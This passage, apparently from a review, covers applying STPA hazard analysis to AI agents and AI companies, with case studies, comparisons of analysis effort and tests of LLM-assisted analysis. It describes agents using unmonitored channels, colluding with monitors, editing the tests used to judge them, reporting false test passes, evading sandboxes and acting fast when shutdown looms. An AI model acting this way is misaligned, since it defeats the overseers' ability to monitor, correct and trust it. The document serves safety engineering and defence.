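In the example, the analyst knew that both agents could edit the file. STPA derives unsafe control actions from the arrows in the control structure, so if nobody has drawn a channel, the analysis lists no unsafe control actions for it and nobody looks for scenarios that involve it.

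A missing channel can also invalidate other parts of the analysis. Suppose one agent writes code, another reviews it, and the company counts the review as an independent check. If the agents share a notes file, the first might write "this module has already passed a security check", and the second might skip that part of the review, even if neither agent intends any harm.

Anything that one agent can write and another can read may become a communication channel between them, as a package server did in the Hugging Face incident. Carlucci and colleagues describe a generic company that monitors agents' code changes, internal messages, file edits and forwarded emails because agents can communicate through them. The company recognises that agents may discover unmonitored channels or use messages to get round restrictions on individual agents. It also recognises that a monitor and the agent it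 watches might collude, because both are advanced models of a similar design.

Drawing every possible connection is impractical, since 100 agents form 4,950 pairs. The analyst can instead list each file, server and database that more than one agent can reach, and note who can write to it and who can read it. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) similarly separates shared memory from each agent's own context, and proposes testing the system by injecting faults into the shared memory. An engineer could also place a harmless, unusual phrase in one agent's workspace and search for it in the other agents' output. This can reveal an unlisted channel, but only if the agents use it during the test.

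### Extensions for coordination and teamwork

Aerospace researchers have extended STPA to controllers that work together. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) classifies how such controllers interact. For example, controllers may exchange messages, observe each other, or only predict what the other will do. They may have been designed together, or they may meet for the first time in use, as agents from two companies might.

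They also define nine dynamics of shared control, including transfers of authority and changes in who belongs to the team. An agent that starts five helpers and stops three of them a minute later changes both the team's membership and its hierarchy. A diagram with a fixed box for each helper would soon be wrong, so the analyst needs one box that represents any number of helpers.

Kopeikin and colleagues extend the third step of STPA with a search for unsafe combinations of control actions. If two controllers can each give or withhold two commands, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations to check. Another eight cases cover the order in which one controller's command starts or ends relative to the other's. Five agents with four commands each have 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million, so the researchers developed an algorithm that limits this growth and automates part of the search.

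Kopeikin developed this work into a method called STPA-Teaming in his doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024). Analysts use the method to look for four kinds of problem with authority, which the two agents can illustrate.

| Problem | Example with the configuration file |
|---|---|
| Gap | Each agent leaves it to the other to check the total memory |
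| Overlap | Both agents may change the same setting, and one undoes the other's change |
| Transfer | A hands the file over to B halfway through a change |
| Mismatch | B must keep the service running but may not reverse A's changes |

Kopeikin tried STPA-Teaming on a design in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together, and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. The result is encouraging, although he was testing his own method.

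An older extension, STPA-Coordination, comes from Kip Johnson's thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017). It guides analysts through four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements that coordination needs. Johnson also extended CAST in the same way and used it to investigate a 2003 friendly-fire accident in Iraq involving a Patriot missile. He reports that the extended CAST identified influences missing from the official investigations.

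*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA-Coordination to a five-day course for Norwegian drone operators. The operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, particularly after swapping roles. Agents could have the same problem, since "the file needs more workers" might be a command or just information. The evidence is limited because the researchers examined only two sessions from one course, and high winds interrupted one of the sessions.

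No published trial appears to have tested either extension on agents built on language models. Even in aerospace, much of the evidence concerns designs not yet in service. Kopeikin and colleagues applied their classification to 101 interactions, and those in planned systems tended to be more complex than those in systems already in use. Language-model agents pose a further difficulty because they can send each other any text, whereas collision-avoidance systems on two aircraft exchange messages with agreed meanings.

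### Shared control and no single controller

When people and AI share control, a person may understand an instruction, but the next controller may receive only part of it. In *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems*, McDermott and Folds (2024) expect misinterpretation by people or machines to cause most accidents in such systems. In one example, a chief executive asks the head of human resources for three candidates for a senior job within 30 days and keeps the final choice for himself. She hires a search firm and gives it a job description and selection criteria.

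If the search firm were an AI agent with access to email, it might offer the job to the best candidate. It would have the criteria and the deadline, but might never have received the condition that the chief executive decides. McDermott and Folds want analysts to trace an order's purpose, rules and authority through each handover, as well as the task. For an agent, the harness should also enforce the limit on its authority by refusing to send an offer without the chief executive's approval.

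AI can also share control by supplying part of a person's process model. An engineer who approves code after reading an AI summary makes the decision, but the AI determines which facts the engineer considers. An analyst who draws the engineer as the only controller has nowhere to record an error in the summary.

A system that crosses company boundaries may have no single controller. Suppose a shop's agent orders extra stock whenever deliveries are late, and its supplier's agent delays deliveries whenever orders rise. Each late delivery produces a larger order, which causes a longer delay. An analyst at either company could see and change only half of the loop. The two companies could set a limit on orders by contract, but somebody first has to analyse both agents together.

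Agreeing on a limit can be difficult even when everyone wants one. Barrett and colleagues suggest that governments and companies with different values may be unable to settle on one coherent set of safety constraints. They cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem does not rule out agreement in a particular case, and two companies that both want to avoid empty shelves have a good chance of agreeing on a limit.

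### When an agent helps write its own checks

In STAMP's hierarchy, each level sets limits for the level below. Hazard H-7 in Carlucci and colleagues' STPA arises when the system under evaluation has influenced the safety criteria, monitoring tools or training data the company uses to evaluate or control it. This can happen gradually, as agent-written baselines spread through a codebase, but an agent can also affect its controllers more directly.

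If an agent writes both the code and its test, it may build the same misunderstanding of a requirement into both, and the code will pass. An agent may also help design the rules that confine it. The generic company asks its model to look for weaknesses in the model's own sandbox, which makes sense because the model may find some that people have missed. But any weakness the model overlooks or leaves out of its report could remain.

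An agent may also help produce its successor by choosing training data or writing training software. A bad habit could then pass to the next model. If both models assess the same work and agree, people may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation when it only reflects the shared habit.

A similar problem affects investigations. *POIROT* (2026) describes a procedure in which the agents involved in a failure discuss it and then vote privately on the cause. Private voting stops them from copying each other's votes, but they have already exchanged views, and the agent that caused the failure may be one of the voters. An investigator could use the votes to decide where to look but should not rely on them alone to determine the cause.

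Carlucci and colleagues explain little about how H-7 arises. They link only one of their 22 unsafe control actions to it, in which the agent writes code with vulnerabilities or other harmful content. Their control structure has no separate boxes for tests, monitors or training. An analyst who added these could write unsafe control actions such as "The agent changes a test when the company uses that test to judge the agent's work [H-7]."

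The constraints for H-7 require the company to establish and maintain its criteria, tools and training data independently of the system. If losses have occurred, the company must also find every safety assessment that relied on the contaminated material, discard the conclusions, and evaluate the system again. Suppose the first version of an agent weakened a test that the company later used to approve versions two, three and four. The company would have to reopen all three approvals, along with any others that depended on tests those versions wrote. It could do this only if it had recorded who wrote each test.

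Complete independence is unrealistic for a company whose agents write much of its code. A practical minimum would be a small set of tests that people write and store where agents can't read or change them. A model from another company could help review the rest, although it might miss some of the same problems.

The hazard analysis itself can also be distorted. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* identifies a hazard in which someone tampers with the system description given to an AI tool for STPA, and so steers the analysis. An agent could skew the analysis by accident if it wrote the description and left out one of its own tools. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) shows that interest in applying STPA to systems that change themselves predates current agents. But conventional self-adaptive software usually chooses among changes its designers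 have specified, while an agent that writes code can make changes nobody specified in advance.

### Agents that act against their limits

AI companies acknowledge that agents sometimes try to evade monitoring or escape their sandboxes. The argument for using STPA here is that it doesn't depend on intent. "The agent sends confidential code outside the company" is an unsafe control action whether the cause is a bug, an attacker's instruction or a goal the agent acquired in training, and a network limit can block it in all three cases. The *UMich Aero Lecture*, which introduces STAMP and STPA, includes intentional losses in its definition of an accident, so it treats security as part of safety.

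William Young and Leveson developed a security version, STPA-Sec, on the same principle. Analysts start from the losses and the system states that could lead to them, and consider attackers later as one possible cause. An organisation can then protect against a dangerous state without predicting who might bring it about. Mylius similarly applied ordinary STPA to an agent whose trustworthiness was unknown, and did not have to decide whether it was hostile. Carlucci and colleagues' loss scenarios also include fabricated feedback and a program that acts rapidly when it detects that someone is about to shut it down.

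The counterargument is that STPA analysts are used to feedback that is missing, late or wrong for reasons unrelated to the person reading it. Comparing a faulty thermometer with a second one can reveal the fault because installing the second doesn't change the first one's readings, but an agent that models its overseers may change its behaviour when they add a second monitor.

Extra monitors also help less against such an agent. If harmful actions occur at random, independent monitors will rarely all miss the same one, but an agent that had learned which actions every monitor misses could take only those. This objection mostly doesn't apply to STPA, because STPA doesn't rely on estimates of how often checks fail.

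More seriously, the list of scenarios may not stay valid. An analyst normally writes a requirement to address each scenario and then moves on, but an adaptive agent may find a way around the new safeguard. Barrett and colleagues compare this kind of contest to the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a military model of decision-making in which the side that completes the loop better tends to win. They also refer to "control inversion", in which an AI system comes to control the people meant to control it.

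An analyst can represent part of an agent's influence on people by treating its reports as control actions as well as feedback. If an engineer releases code whenever the agent reports that the tests have passed, the report effectively controls the release. The unsafe control action is reporting a pass when the tests have failed. The engineer can remove this control action by relying on the test log instead. However, no analyst can list everything an agent might write to influence a particular person.

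STPA is therefore useful for finding where safety depends on an agent's cooperation, but it cannot show that a safeguard will hold against an agent that adapts to it. To test this, a company needs a red team, whose members act as an agent trying to defeat the safeguards. Mylius assumes that a red team has tested the safeguards before deployment and leaves that work out of his analysis.

### Systems far more capable than their overseers

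Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether their framework applies to artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most intellectual tasks, or to superintelligence, which would far exceed them. They add that no evidence on this can exist yet.

The use of STPA to analyse companies offers one reason for optimism. A chief executive controls thousands of people who are collectively far more capable than the executive. The executive doesn't need to understand every job, because managers, auditors and rules each control part of the organisation. Similarly, a person might be able to enforce a simple limit on an AI system, such as a spending cap, without understanding how the system works.

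Barrett and colleagues accept that the comparison is imperfect, partly because AI systems may pursue goals more or less strongly than people do. A company's employees also have different interests and can report one another, while thousands of copies of one model might all behave the same way. A chief executive can hire an auditor who understands accounts as well as the accountants do, but the only equally capable auditor for a superintelligence might be another AI system, which its overseers would also have to control.

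They also consider the objection that a control structure is pointless if nobody can control such a system. They reply that modelling the structure could help designers see that the system is uncontrollable and that they should not build it. This reply is in some tension with their statement elsewhere that the framework is not meant to answer whether developers should train or deploy more capable systems, though an analysis could inform that decision. For example, if a constraint requires people to detect a harmful plan before the system acts, and no available feedback would let them do so, the design does not meet the constraint.

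Finding no unaddressed scenario would be much weaker evidence, because the system might be controllable or might be able to do something the analysts had not imagined. The second possibility becomes more likely as the gap in ability between the system and the analysts grows. STPA could therefore give a company a reason to reject a design for a superintelligent system, but not a good enough reason to approve one.

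No one appears to have published a reply to Barrett and colleagues on this question. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) asks more broadly whether STAMP's usefulness carries over to AI systems at all, and whether its tools need to change because developers often specify these systems through examples instead of step-by-step procedures. Researchers can test these broader questions on agents already in use, which they can't do with the question about superintelligence.

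## What the analyses have found and what they cost

Most of the evidence on whether STPA finds hazards that other methods miss, and on how much work it takes, comes from outside AI. People who develop or teach STPA produced much of this evidence.

### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA finds more causes of accidents than older methods and takes less time and money. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) repeat this claim, but they also say that a major limitation is the number of results engineers must produce and maintain.

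In his trial of STPA-Teaming, Kopeikin compared his results with an earlier analysis of the same aircraft design. A second analysis may find more simply because it goes into more detail. A fair comparison would instead give two teams the same system, documents and number of hours, with one team using STPA and the other an older method. Engineers who didn't know which team had produced each finding would then judge which findings were real.

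Regulators' interest in STPA goes back more than a decade. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Review of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) method and results* (2013) considered whether the FAA could use STPA as a formal tool, using a new way of spacing aircraft as its test case. vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, describe a joint study that the FAA later ran with other aviation authorities. The study is more independent than most trials because its reviewers did not invent the method, although Thomas, who also took part, co-wrote the STPA handbook. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) assessed the method for the FAA in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, which carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

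The aircraft industry's guidance treats STPA as an addition to its existing methods. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) presents AIR6913, a document for companies that already follow the standard safety process for civil aircraft. It describes STPA as a "supplemental lens", meant to support the existing process and be supported by it. For AI, Carlucci and colleagues would likewise use STPA alongside tests of the model.

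### Google's pilot

The most quoted figures for software come from a pilot at Google, which Mylius cites from a 2021 presentation. Two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They identified defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

This claim shows that an STPA can lead engineers to defects that matter in practice. It is weaker evidence that STPA would have prevented the incidents. Analysts who know about an outage may look harder at the part of the system that caused it. Someone would also have had to choose these defects from a longer list of findings and fix them in time. The figures also leave out incidents that the analysis would have missed. Preventing four major incidents would be impressive if there were only five in total, but might not justify the work if there were forty.

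For a stronger test, analysts could store a dated list of their findings before the incidents happen, and a year later someone else could compare it with the incident records. A company that doesn't want to wait could pick a past incident and give analysts who don't know about it only the design documents from before it.

Google kept using the method after the pilot, and describes STAMP as a response to the growing complexity of its services. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), published by the computing association USENIX, explains how the company uses STAMP in its production systems. It says that Google's engineers had usually reasoned from cause to effect along the flow of data, and looked for patterns in reports on past failures. This approach depends partly on failures that have already happened. USENIX's *STPA for Software Systems* lists a Google engineer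 who has applied STPA and related methods for five years. A company would probably not keep paying for a useless method, but Google's continued use does not show how many hazards STPA finds.

When Google's trainers introduce STPA to a new team, they often find missing or inadequate feedback in the team's design. According to Google, most developers think carefully about how a system sends commands but spend less time on how it detects their effects. Carlucci and colleagues found similar gaps in AI companies' published safety frameworks, where several control actions had no feedback channel.

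### A research agent at an AI company

Mylius's study of an internal research agent is one of the few to apply STPA to a frontier AI company. He started with a threat model of 18 hazards and focused on one, the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders. He then traced four unsafe control actions to loss scenarios. He chose the four actions for variety and does not claim they are the most important.

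Mylius's analysis of the shutdown command shows how the procedure can uncover organisational problems. The team running the safeguards might not shut down the deployment during a leak, might shut it down when there is no leak, might act too late, or might keep it shut down long after resolving the problem. He asked why the team would act too late and identified a scenario in which commercial pressure delays the shutdown.

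Mylius lists two causes besides the team's faith in closer monitoring and its lack of authority over research managers. The company's research goals conflict with its security procedures, and decision-makers underestimate how much damage a leak would do compared with a delay. Giving security staff more authority would address only one of the four causes, and staff who think monitoring is enough may not use that authority. He adds that a delay sets a precedent for overriding security the next time.

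A manager might have predicted this problem without STPA. STPA helps by having analysts ask the same questions about every control action, so that finding the problem depends less on somebody happening to think of it. Mylius compared his results with a published sketch of a safety case for the same scenario and found causes that the sketch should address. But the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so this was an easy test for STPA. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

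He also worked from a published scenario and had no company records. Carlucci and colleagues used public documents too, and were surprised by how much they could do with them. Checking their findings would require data that only developers have. No published STPA of a frontier AI developer appears to have used the developer's internal data.

### An analysis by insiders

Analysts at the Aerospace Corporation, a US organisation that supports space programmes, had inside knowledge when they studied one of their employer's AI systems. *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) describes software that reads weekly reports from managers who work with customers. One language model picks out paragraphs with a negative tone as possible risks. Another compares these paragraphs across customers, and if two are at least 65% similar, the software sends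 them to a person as a possible risk to several customers.

One hazard, unrelated to either model, was that managers might leave bad news out of their reports. Training could not help a model find a risk that nobody had written down. The remedy was for the chief engineer's office to ask managers for negative items and track how many they reported and where the items came from. An evaluation of the models alone would not have tested for this hazard.

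Crombie and Byrne drew 13 control structures, identified 155 loss scenarios and proposed more than 100 remedies. The number of scenarios is a poor measure of how dangerous the system was, partly because they produced 39 of them by writing three for each control structure. They concluded that STPA was useful, but they did not compare it with another method or report how many of the remedies the company adopted. The system was much simpler than a coding agent, because it only flagged text for a person to read.

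### Different analysts, different results

NASA's *Scoping, tailoring, and abstraction refinement in the hazard assessment process* (2024) describes hazard analysis, including STPA and the older method HazOp, as "a guided human enumeration". People decide what to examine and then ask what-if questions about it, so two competent teams may produce different lists.

As Carlucci and colleagues point out, a written analysis at least lets others inspect the analysts' judgements, but a reviewer can only inspect what the analysts recorded. If a shared notes file appears in neither the diagram nor the text, nothing prompts the reviewer to ask about it.

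A company could learn something from the disagreement by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Together they have found 50. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so if it is equally good at finding the rest, its 30 scenarios are half of all there are:

**estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60**

This suggests that about ten scenarios remain. The calculation, which ecologists also use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. Both teams are likely to miss the scenarios that are hardest to find, so the true number is probably higher.

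### No probabilities and no ranking

An executive with 200 scenarios and money to address 20 will want to know which are most likely. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their scenarios by likelihood because they had no data on how often events occur inside AI companies, and they thought estimates made without it would look more reliable than they were. They leave ranking to analysts inside a company, who can see its incident history, monitoring volumes and review workload.

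Quantitative risk modelling, unlike STPA, estimates how likely a threat is. The analyst breaks the threat into steps, estimates the probability of each, and combines the estimates. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has used this approach for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Analysts of cyberattacks have a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, MITRE ATT&CK, and decades of evidence about real attacks. Analysts of loss of control over AI systems have no agreed list of steps and no past catastrophes from which to estimate probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues also consider tests of what models tend to do too immature to supply reliable numbers.

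| | Quantitative risk modelling | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| What it starts from | A sequence of steps that leads to harm | Losses, hazards and a control structure |
| What it needs | A probability for every step | People who know how the system and the organisation work |
| What it produces | An estimate of how likely the harm is, or how much it would cost | Unsafe control actions, their causes and requirements |
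| Main weakness for AI agents | Little data for many of the steps | No basis for deciding which scenario is most likely |

Small uncertainties multiply in a quantitative model. If a loss requires four steps and each has a probability between 10% and 30%, the probability of the loss is between 0.01% and 0.81%, an 81-fold range. This calculation also assumes that the steps are independent. Commercial pressure could both make a late shutdown more likely and weaken the monitoring, which would make the true probability higher.

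Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best option when data is scarce and the harm could be severe. He would focus the work by choosing one loss and pursuing only the unsafe control actions that could lead to it. Analysts would still need a detailed control structure but could skip many of the scenarios. This approach ranks by severity without assessing likelihood.

A company can also use the two methods together, taking the steps from STPA and some of the numbers from its own tests. If staff delayed the shutdown in four out of 20 realistic drills, 20% would be a rough first estimate of that step's probability.

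### Hours, skills and quality

Even a small system can produce hundreds of scenarios to analyze. In an example from Raeisdanaei and colleagues, a system has 20 control actions. Four types of unsafe control action for each would give 80 entries, and four types of loss scenario for each entry would give 320. At 15 minutes per scenario, the analysis would take 80 hours before anyone designs a remedy. The number of scenarios in this example grows in proportion to the number of control actions, since each adds at most 16, although the paper describes the growth as potentially exponential. The total could be higher, since Carlucci and colleagues generated about 11 scenarios for each unsafe control action.

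The reported effort varies widely.

| Project | Effort | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's reliability pilot | Two engineers, part-time for five months | Defects connected with at least four major incidents |
| A programme that curates training on generative AI | Three people, about 50 hours in total over four months | An analysis its authors called accurate but "not exhaustive" |
| A US information system where errors have serious consequences | A government-funded team over several years | The project did not produce the expected outcomes |

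The second project, from *STPA for Program Management* (2025), analysed the management of a training programme, not an AI system, so it mainly shows that a limited analysis can require few resources.

The third shows that a large budget and talented engineers are not enough. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes how an auditor compared the team's work with SAE standard J3307 to help decide whether the project should proceed, change course or pause. The audit happened partly by luck and partly because an influential insider knew enough about STPA to support it. A company could instead schedule a similar check after the first few weeks, which could catch a badly drawn control structure before the team derives hundreds of entries from it.

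Drawing that structure is also hard to teach. Google found a two-day workshop too short for people to learn how much detail to include. Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* discusses adapting the method to be more practical for commercial software. Mylius expects someone who already works in system safety to learn STPA in a few weeks. An AI researcher without that background would probably need longer, or help from someone experienced.

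Speed matters more at an AI company because the system changes often, and an analysis that takes five months may describe a model the company has already replaced. Mylius replies that much of the work is reusable. That argument is most convincing for organisational findings. If security staff lack the authority to stop an agent, they will still lack it when the next model arrives. Findings about what a particular model can do may not last as long.

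A long list of scenarios can also give false comfort. Its length depends on how finely the analysts divide the system, and a company reduces its risk only by acting on the findings. A better report to executives would state how many scenarios led to a requirement, how many of those requirements engineers have tested, and which serious scenarios remain unresolved.

### Using AI to do the analysis

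Much of STPA is asking the same questions about each control action, which makes it a natural task for a language model. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that in earlier tests of ChatGPT and similar tools, people judged at most about half of the output correct.

Their own test used GPT-4o and an example from the STPA handbook, an aircraft braking system. They gave the model a picture of the control structure, lists of losses and hazards, and some sample answers, and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged the results.

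| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The 98% success rate for loss scenarios overstates how useful they were. The list of hazards included some from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these. One was about a satellite that loses communication and can't collect scientific data. The judges marked all 22 as correct and useful. The researchers defend this on the grounds that a scenario may be linked directly to a hazard, but a scenario about a satellite doesn't help an engineer working on aircraft brakes. Without those 22, at most 27 of the 50 were useful for the system under analysis.

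The researchers also tested whether the model could link hazards to losses. Its answers matched the handbook on 66 of 75 pairs and included every link the handbook lists. The other nine were extra links, and the researchers argue that some of these are valid links missing from the handbook. GPT-4o may have been trained on the answers, since the handbook is public. The test also did not measure how many important unsafe control actions the model missed, which matters most if people will rely on the list.

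*Who Analyses the Analyser?* tests a tool meant to prevent such omissions. Its software creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type, and the language model must either fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply. This guarantees that no type is skipped, but not that the answers are good. When one model returned cut-off answers for eight entries, the software recorded them as "not applicable". A reviewer who didn't check the log could take these entries to mean that no hazard existed.

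The number of unsafe control actions identified depended heavily on the model. The researchers used five models to analyze an automatic car brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183, about four times as many. Repeating the runs with four of the models changed the totals only slightly. The study does not establish that the longer list contained more real hazards, because no safety engineers independently judged the entries.

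The wording of the system description also affected the results. When the researchers lengthened a description from 227 words to 490 without adding any components, the number of unsafe control actions identified rose from 48 to 80. A 66-word version produced 60. A company comparing two AI-generated analyses may mistake a change in wording for a change in risk unless it keeps the description the same.

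The researchers derived eight principles for governing such tools by applying STPA to the tool itself, and they also tested whether AI models would arrive at the same principles. A pair of advanced models analysed the tool and touched on all eight, but the prompt had included the principles, which weakens this evidence. A weaker pair covered only three with the same prompt and six when given no principles. An earlier experiment had suggested that fuller instructions improved coverage, but the researchers report that this result disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled settings.

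Specific instructions improved the models' behaviour. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke errors, such as inventing a safety standard or skipping a type of unsafe control action, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Giving the models 21 principles for carrying out an analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The researchers wrote both the principles and the scoring rules, so safety engineers still need to confirm that a higher score means a better analysis.

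These results support using a language model to suggest entries that people then check. To find out what the model misses, a company could have experts analyse one part of the system without AI and compare their list with the model's. Running the models is unlikely to cost too much, since all the experiments in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* cost only tens of dollars. The main expense is the time of people who can judge whether a suggested hazard is real.

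### Who uses STPA on AI systems

Military and space organisations were early users. One early paper came from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which works for the US Department of Defense. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) proposed STPA for a system that answers questions about military planning orders. A single order can run to more than 100 pages, so the system could save planners a lot of time. Schulker chose STPA because developers already have plenty of AI principles, benchmarks and tools, but struggle to tell which matter for their own system. An analysis that starts from a bad planning decision can help them choose.

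It is less clear whether frontier AI companies use STPA on their models. Google uses it on production systems, but that does not show that Google DeepMind uses it on AI models. Mylius found no systematic hazard analysis method in the safety frameworks he reviewed in 2025. However, companies have since revised their frameworks, and they may use methods they do not publish.

Mylius proposes a small pilot for companies that have no such method. One or two people would analyse a single threat, interview the staff who know the system, and compare their findings with the risks the company had already identified. They would record the hours spent, the number of new scenarios and the severity of the losses. He also suggests that companies share definitions and common parts of their control structures through an industry group such as the Frontier Model Forum, so that each new analysis takes less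 work than the last.
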